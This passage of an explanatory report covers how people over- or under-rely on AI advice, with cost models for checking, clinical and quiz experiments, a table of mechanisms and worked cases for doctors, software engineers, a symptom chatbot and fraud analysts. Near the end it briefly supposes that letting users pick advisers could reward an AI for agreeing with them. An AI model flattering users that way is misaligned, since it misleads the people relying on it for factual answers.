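The formula treats a check as all or nothing, although people can usually catch more errors by spending more time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In one example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through costs 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking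 time is

κ × ln(error rate / threshold),

which is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10%, 9 minutes at 5%, and less than one minute at 1%.

If people follow this policy, errors get through at the same rate of 0.85% whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 1%. A better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold. Making errors easier to find lowers the threshold, so fewer errors get through. But the model assumes that a check never makes a correct answer wrong, so the true threshold is probably higher.

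Users also have to know the error rate. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does can lose 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later damage. Someone who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes in extra checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, an organisation would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

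### Expertise, time pressure and delayed outcomes

Expertise makes people better at catching wrong advice, but even experts miss a lot of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop may be smaller with a real system. Still, an organisation can't assume that a senior reviewer will catch the AI's mistakes.

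Time pressure can make mistakes worse without making them more frequent. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI two weeks later. For half the images, they had only ten seconds. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without the time limit. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

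The delay from answering first also matters more when work is urgent. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 paper on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and were about as accurate as with the other arrangements. An answer-first step that helps in an unhurried review may therefore slow an emergency decision without improving it.

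Delayed outcomes weaken feedback because people have to work out which decision caused the result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people made a series of decisions with several AI agents and learned the outcome only later. They had trouble identifying which decisions caused a failure, so they corrected their behaviour weakly or in the wrong place. Feedback on such work should show how much each decision contributed to the result, as well as whether the whole task succeeded.

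Most experiments on decisions made with AI don't test learning from outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 such studies, only six of which told participants whether their decisions had been right. Most experimental results are therefore a better guide to work where outcomes arrive late or never than to work where people soon find out if they were wrong.

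## Choosing a mechanism step by step, with worked cases

If an organisation first finds out how its users' trust differs from the AI's reliability, it can rule out most mechanisms before testing any. The following steps are inferred from the evidence and have not been tested as a protocol.

1. On a sample of cases, record the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the person's decision with the AI's help.
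2. Work out whether the two together can beat the better one alone. If they can't, use the better one and audit a sample of its answers.
3. Find out whether people follow the AI at the wrong overall rate or in the wrong cases.
4. Establish how soon outcomes arrive, what a check costs, and how much time and skill users have.
5. Shortlist the mechanisms that fit.
6. Test them against plain AI advice, counting both kinds of error and the time taken.
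7. Repeat the work when the model changes.

### What the sample shows

The person has to answer before seeing any advice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people made errors more like the model's when they had its help, so you can't tell from answers given with help what people would have caught alone. Past cases with known outcomes are the easiest to use.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a simple test for the second step. On yes-or-no questions where the AI is more accurate than the person and people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees, the pair beats the AI only if people are right more often than wrong when they overrule it. The test uses counts to express the same condition that Schemmer and colleagues expressed with RAIR and RSR.

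Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical studies. In three of them, clinicians with AI help beat both the AI and their own first answers. The table compares one failure with one success, using the published counts. The two rows on advice cover only cases where the clinician and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Knee scans, 12 radiologists | Bowel videos, 21 endoscopists |
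|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone, % right | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| AI alone, % right | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| Clinician after advice, % right | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Right advice accepted | 16% (46 of 284) | 77% (827 of 1,078) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 9% (21 of 223) | 36% (540 of 1,494) |

The radiologists overruled the AI 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases, so they failed the test. Yet a study that measured only over-reliance would have ranked them far above the endoscopists, because they accepted little advice of any kind and so accepted much less wrong advice.

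In all four failures, the clinicians seem to have corrected the AI too often. The AI was more accurate than they were, but they rejected between 59% and 84% of its right advice and accepted no more than about 15% of its wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A forcing step would probably have made the overcorrection worse.

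Failing the test means that the present arrangement doesn't work, but there may still be something to gain. The radiologists were right in 223 cases that the AI got wrong, or 14% of the total. Such cases may be hard to find in advance, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, but combining the two raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong, so it couldn't be used to decide which items to give to people.

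A large gap in accuracy doesn't settle the question either. In the quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, people alone answered just over a third of the questions correctly. Teams of people and AIs got 81.7% right, while always using the answer from the team's best AI would have got about 75%. People contributed by choosing between the AIs' answers, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both.

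If first answers are impractical to collect, another way to decide which cases need a person is to show people a calibrated probability from the AI and record how often they then answer correctly, as in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). For example, if the AI is 95% sure of an answer and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide such cases alone. If it is 60% sure and people who see that figure are right 68% of the time, a person should decide.

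### From the diagnosis to a shortlist

The third step separates reliance loss from discrimination loss, and the fourth removes mechanisms that won't work in the setting. Feedback is possible if outcomes arrive within hours, but if they take a year, the organisation needs old cases to teach from. Where users lack the skill to find an error, prompting them to look harder helps little.

In the table, "rate" means a mechanism mainly changes how often people follow the AI, and "cases" means it can change which advice they follow.

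| Mechanism | Loss addressed | What it needs | Main cost | Avoid when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time signal | Cases | A score that separates right answers from wrong ones | Confident mistakes become more convincing | The model is often confidently wrong |
| Post hoc feedback | Rate; cases if sorted by type | Outcomes that arrive soon and often | Overreaction to single failures | Outcomes come late or never |
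| Lessons on error regions | Cases | Errors with a pattern, and cases with known answers | Training, repeated after updates | Errors are random or updates frequent |
| Feedback on the user's own accuracy | Rate | Practice cases with known answers | People who underestimated themselves may become too sure | Users already know how good they are |
| Forcing steps | Rate; sometimes cases | Time, and users who can find errors | Time and rejected good advice | Users already follow the AI too little |
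| Selective advice | Both | A prediction of when advice will help | Users read meaning into silence | People's reaction is unpredictable |
| Routing to the AI or a person | Both | Each one's accuracy on each kind of case | Nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes | A person must decide every case |
| Abstention | Cases | A model that can tell when it is unsure | Fewer answers | Users have no better source |
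| Evidence without a verdict | Cases | Evidence that users can judge | Reading time | Users can't weigh the evidence |
| Debate or a second AI | Cases | Models that make different mistakes | Reading time | A single AI is nearly always right |
| An assistant that only asks questions | Rate | Users who have the facts or can find them | No new information | The user lacks a fact |
| Signals that adapt to trust | Rate | A good estimate of each user's trust | Misdirected warnings, scope for manipulation | Nobody can measure trust well |
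| Scores transformed for the reader | Rate | Tests of how users read scores | The number is no longer literally true | Other people or software use the score |
| Scores fitted to the user's confidence | Cases | The user's confidence before advice, many past outcomes | An extra step in every case | Few outcomes exist |
| A plainer manner | Rate | Control over the model's wording | Some users like it less | Users already rely too little |
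| Pay for accuracy | Both | Decisions that can be scored | Money, and attempts to game the rule | Effort can't reveal the answer |
| Accountability | Rate | Review of acceptances as well as overrides | Paperwork and defensive choices | Only overrides need a justification |
| Inserted known errors | Measures both | Realistic errors and secure labels | Suspicion of correct work | An altered output could escape |
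| Independent second reader | Cases | Two judgements made separately | Up to twice the human work | Mistakes are cheap |

A shortlist of two or three mechanisms is enough. Adding more at once makes each harder to assess, and combining two kinds of question did not clearly help in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

### Testing the shortlist

The comparison group should get the same AI advice without the mechanism, because a comparison with no AI mixes the benefit of the mechanism with the benefit of the advice. The main difficulty is finding enough wrong answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of wrong advice people accept, each group needs about 350 separate judgements of wrong advice. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, each group needs about 7,000 cases to get that many.

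A test set with extra AI errors gives results faster, but they then need reweighting to the real error rate. Suppose people given plain advice are right in 90% of cases where the AI is right and 40% where it is wrong, while people given a forcing step are right in 86% and 55%. In a test where the AI is wrong half the time, the forcing step raises accuracy from 65% to 70.5%. At an error rate of 5%, it lowers accuracy from 87.5% to about 84.5%. Because people also behave differently when errors are rare, the better option should be tried on a small scale in ordinary work before everyone gets it.

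User ratings can't replace this test. In another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation increased their confidence without improving their answers.

### When the model changes

A better model may remove the reason for involving a person. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen to their fact-checking task if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would pass far fewer cases to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. They only had to run the new model on the cases, without a new experiment with people, because they already knew how accurate people were at each displayed probability. This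 shortcut assumes that people react to a given probability the same way whichever model it comes from.

A model can also get worse on the cases an organisation sees. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) lowered the accuracy of an AI's advice from about 80% to 70% and then 60%. Its rules for when to involve a person still performed competitively, but only after the researchers had retrained them at each level. That is a reason to redo the choice when a model's accuracy falls, since the old rule may no longer work.

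*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 works, cites field research in which frequent updates and inconsistent behaviour weakened people's trust even when performance remained acceptable. Changing the interface with every update can add to the problem, so it makes sense to rerun the sample after each update and change what users see only if the result calls for it.

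### A doctor whose outcomes arrive months later

A hospital doctor consults a language model about difficult diagnoses, and the final diagnosis often takes months. Feedback on current cases is too slow, but the hospital has old cases with known outcomes.

Recent trials differ on whether doctors rely on AI too much or too little. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Doctors who were given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Bad advice therefore lowered scores despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

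In Kenya, the problem looked more like under-reliance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the most serious kind of alert and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe. The officers followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and the experts judged the officers' response clinically unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The model improved the officers' notes, but treatment failure was about 2% in both groups, though the trial could not rule out a modest benefit.

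The hospital therefore has to take its own sample. If its doctors make both kinds of mistake, a reasonable choice is to have the doctor record a diagnosis first, have the AI analyse the case without seeing that diagnosis, and send serious disagreements to a second doctor who judges independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent judgements was more accurate than giving people AI advice. Suppose the diagnosis is yes-or-no, each doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first doctor and the AI are then both right in 68% of cases and disagree in 29%. If the second doctor is right in 80% of the disagreements, the final diagnosis is right in 91% of all cases, and each case needs an average of 1.29 doctors. The real gain would be smaller, because disputed cases tend to be hard for everyone.

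A signal might achieve much of this with less effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus a score and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial can't separate the effects of the two parts of the signal, and the errors were again planted deliberately, in half of the cases. Other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves.

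Two findings would change the choice. If the traffic light caught most of the AI's natural errors on the hospital's old cases, the hospital could use it and have the second doctor review fewer cases. If the doctors' overrides were usually wrong, as with the knee scans, the hospital should instead show the doctors how their record compares with the AI's and make the AI's evidence easier to check.

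Even then, it would be hasty to conclude that the task should be automated. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites two earlier trials in which doctors with a language model did no better than the model alone. But a model working alone on a written case is given a finished description, whereas in a clinic someone has to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

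### An engineer with automatic tests

An engineer approves an AI agent's changes to a company's software, and automatic tests show within minutes whether the program still works. The test results are both fast feedback and a signal, and they don't depend on the agent's confidence. But they cover only what the tests examine, the same weakness that let defects through in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The best choice is probably to have the engineer do more of the work before the code is written. The engineer lists what must be true of the result, including what should happen when something goes wrong, and turns that list into tests. The agent may write the test code, but if it also decides what to test, it can overlook the same requirement in both the code and the tests.

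Reading every line afterwards is then worthwhile only for some changes. Suppose 2% of changes that pass the tests contain a serious defect, reading a change takes 20 minutes and catches 40% of defects, and a missed defect causes 600 minutes of later work. Reading saves 0.02 × 0.4 × 600 = 4.8 minutes on average, much less than the 20 minutes it takes. For code that handles payments or passwords, where a missed defect might cause 6,000 minutes of work, reading saves 48 minutes on average, more than twice the time it takes.

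The company can use evidence to set the boundary. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts evaluate a sample of an AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. Their evaluations determine which answers the system releases and which it passes to an expert, with a limit on the error rate among released answers. The company would sort changes by type and stop reading changes of a given type only when the error rate in a sample of them was low enough.

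A poor result from mutation testing would change the choice. In mutation testing, software puts small faults into the code and counts how many the tests catch. If the tests miss a third of them, a pass is weak evidence that the code works, and the engineer should go back to reading changes until the tests improve.

### A member of the public with symptoms

Someone with a severe headache asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor. They have no training and may never learn what was wrong, and nobody can make them follow a procedure. They also can't easily check the answer, so reminding them to verify it does little good.

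Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 people in the UK and ten invented scenarios. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. When the models worked alone from the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. A control group that used web searches or their own knowledge named conditions better than the people using the models and chose what to do about as well.

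Much of the loss came before users had any advice to accept or reject. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. The models' responses included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and users often omitted it from their final answer. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

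The developer should therefore have the chatbot ask about warning signs before it advises, then recommend one clear course of action. The chatbot should hand the person over to a clinician or an emergency line when it can't rule out something serious. This combines questions with abstention, and the abstention rule should be strict. If missing an emergency does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, the chatbot should advise staying at home only when it is more than 99% sure that this is safe.

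This kind of use has some early support. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a study in which doctors watched every conversation. No conversation met the researchers' preset conditions for stopping, but the doctors made corrections or additions in up to six. The true rate of conversations that meet those conditions could still be as high as 3%, and the study had no comparison group. Doctors who receive a chatbot's findings do not necessarily copy them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Their doctors' notes were not detectably different from those of doctors whose patients had not used it.

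The developer could let the chatbot advise more people directly if real users sought care more appropriately after using it. A study by Cotte and colleagues found this improvement with an AI symptom checker, according to a summary by Cheng (2026) on the website 2 Minute Medicine. The evidence has to come from real users, because Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real users fared. They recommend systematic tests with users before any public release.

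### A fraud analyst with 30 seconds a case

An analyst has half a minute to decide whether to block each card payment that an AI has flagged. That is too short for an independent first answer, a debate or a page of evidence. The practical first step is routing, which reduces the number of cases the analyst must review. If the AI settles half of the queue, the analyst has a minute for each remaining case.

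The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is a useful comparison, although its participants judged whether statements were true, not whether payments were fraudulent. The time in the table is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided alone.

| Who decided | % right | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9 | 48 |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3 | 45 |
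| People who saw one of three levels | 72.5 | 45 |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7 | 16 |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9 | 20 |

Leaving everything to the AI would have been about 73.3% accurate. Routing was more accurate than that and took less than half the human time of showing people advice on every statement. Showing the AI's probability on the remaining cases added almost nothing, so the analyst's screen could use that space for facts about the payment. Content moderators face a similar volume of decisions, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposed letting an AI handle some of them, also because advising people case by case doesn't scale.

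An uncertain case isn't worth an analyst's time if nothing they could find would change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) uses this as the test for human review. Suppose a missed fraud costs 200 and blocking a genuine payment costs 5. Blocking is then better when the chance of fraud is above 5/205, or about 2.4%. If the AI estimates a 30% chance and the facts on the analyst's screen never bring it below 10%, the payment should be blocked without review. Review is more useful when the estimated chance of fraud is near 2.4%, because the analyst's findings could then change the decision.

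Cardholder complaints reveal some of the frauds that got through, but no similar record shows which blocked payments were legitimate. The bank should contact a random sample of customers whose payments it blocked, and have analysts examine a sample of payments that the AI approved. If the samples show a new kind of fraud that the AI approves with confidence, the bank should send payments of that kind back to analysts. If analysts do no better than the AI on the cases they receive, the bank should stop routing cases to them and have them audit instead.

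### Who makes the choice

The person who uses the AI seldom chooses the mechanism. A developer decides what the model can show, and an employer decides how long each case may take. Either may ignore costs that fall on someone else. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, each error does 1,000 of damage, and a check that costs 5 per case catches half of the errors. Leaving aside right answers that people wrongly reject, the check prevents an average of 10 of damage per case, for a net gain of 5. An employer that bears only 200 of the damage from each error saves 2 per case and pays 5, a net loss of 3, so it has a reason to drop the check even though the check is worth keeping overall.

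Employers may also choose a tool for its speed. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) tested 134 industrial decision-makers, who answered questions about factory data with either a chatbot or an ordinary dashboard. The chatbot reduced their mental workload and saved time on the easier tasks, but neither tool was consistently more accurate. Those savings can be a good reason to buy the chatbot, as long as nobody presents them as better decisions.

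A developer may have less reason to build a good reliability signal as its model improves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) measures the value of such a signal by the losses users avoid when they use it to decide which tasks not to give the AI, and shows that this value shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable. The average gain can be small even when the few remaining errors seriously harm the people they affect.

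Leaving the choice to users doesn't remove the conflict. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people choosing an AI adviser for new tasks moved towards advisers whose recommendations had fitted their values. This is sensible for a personal decision, but on a factual question it could reward an adviser for agreeing with the user. People were also more likely to refuse AI help altogether when the AI would act for them than when it would only advise on the same task. An employer that turns an adviser into an agent therefore shouldn't assume that staff or customers still consent.

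The choice depends most on the figures set for the harm of each kind of mistake, so the people who would suffer those mistakes should have a say in the figures. For the fraud desk, that includes customers whose genuine payments the bank blocks. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* recommends checking which groups of people lose human review when a system decides which cases get it. A buyer should test the shortlisted mechanisms itself, on its own cases, because the seller has an interest in how often people use the product.
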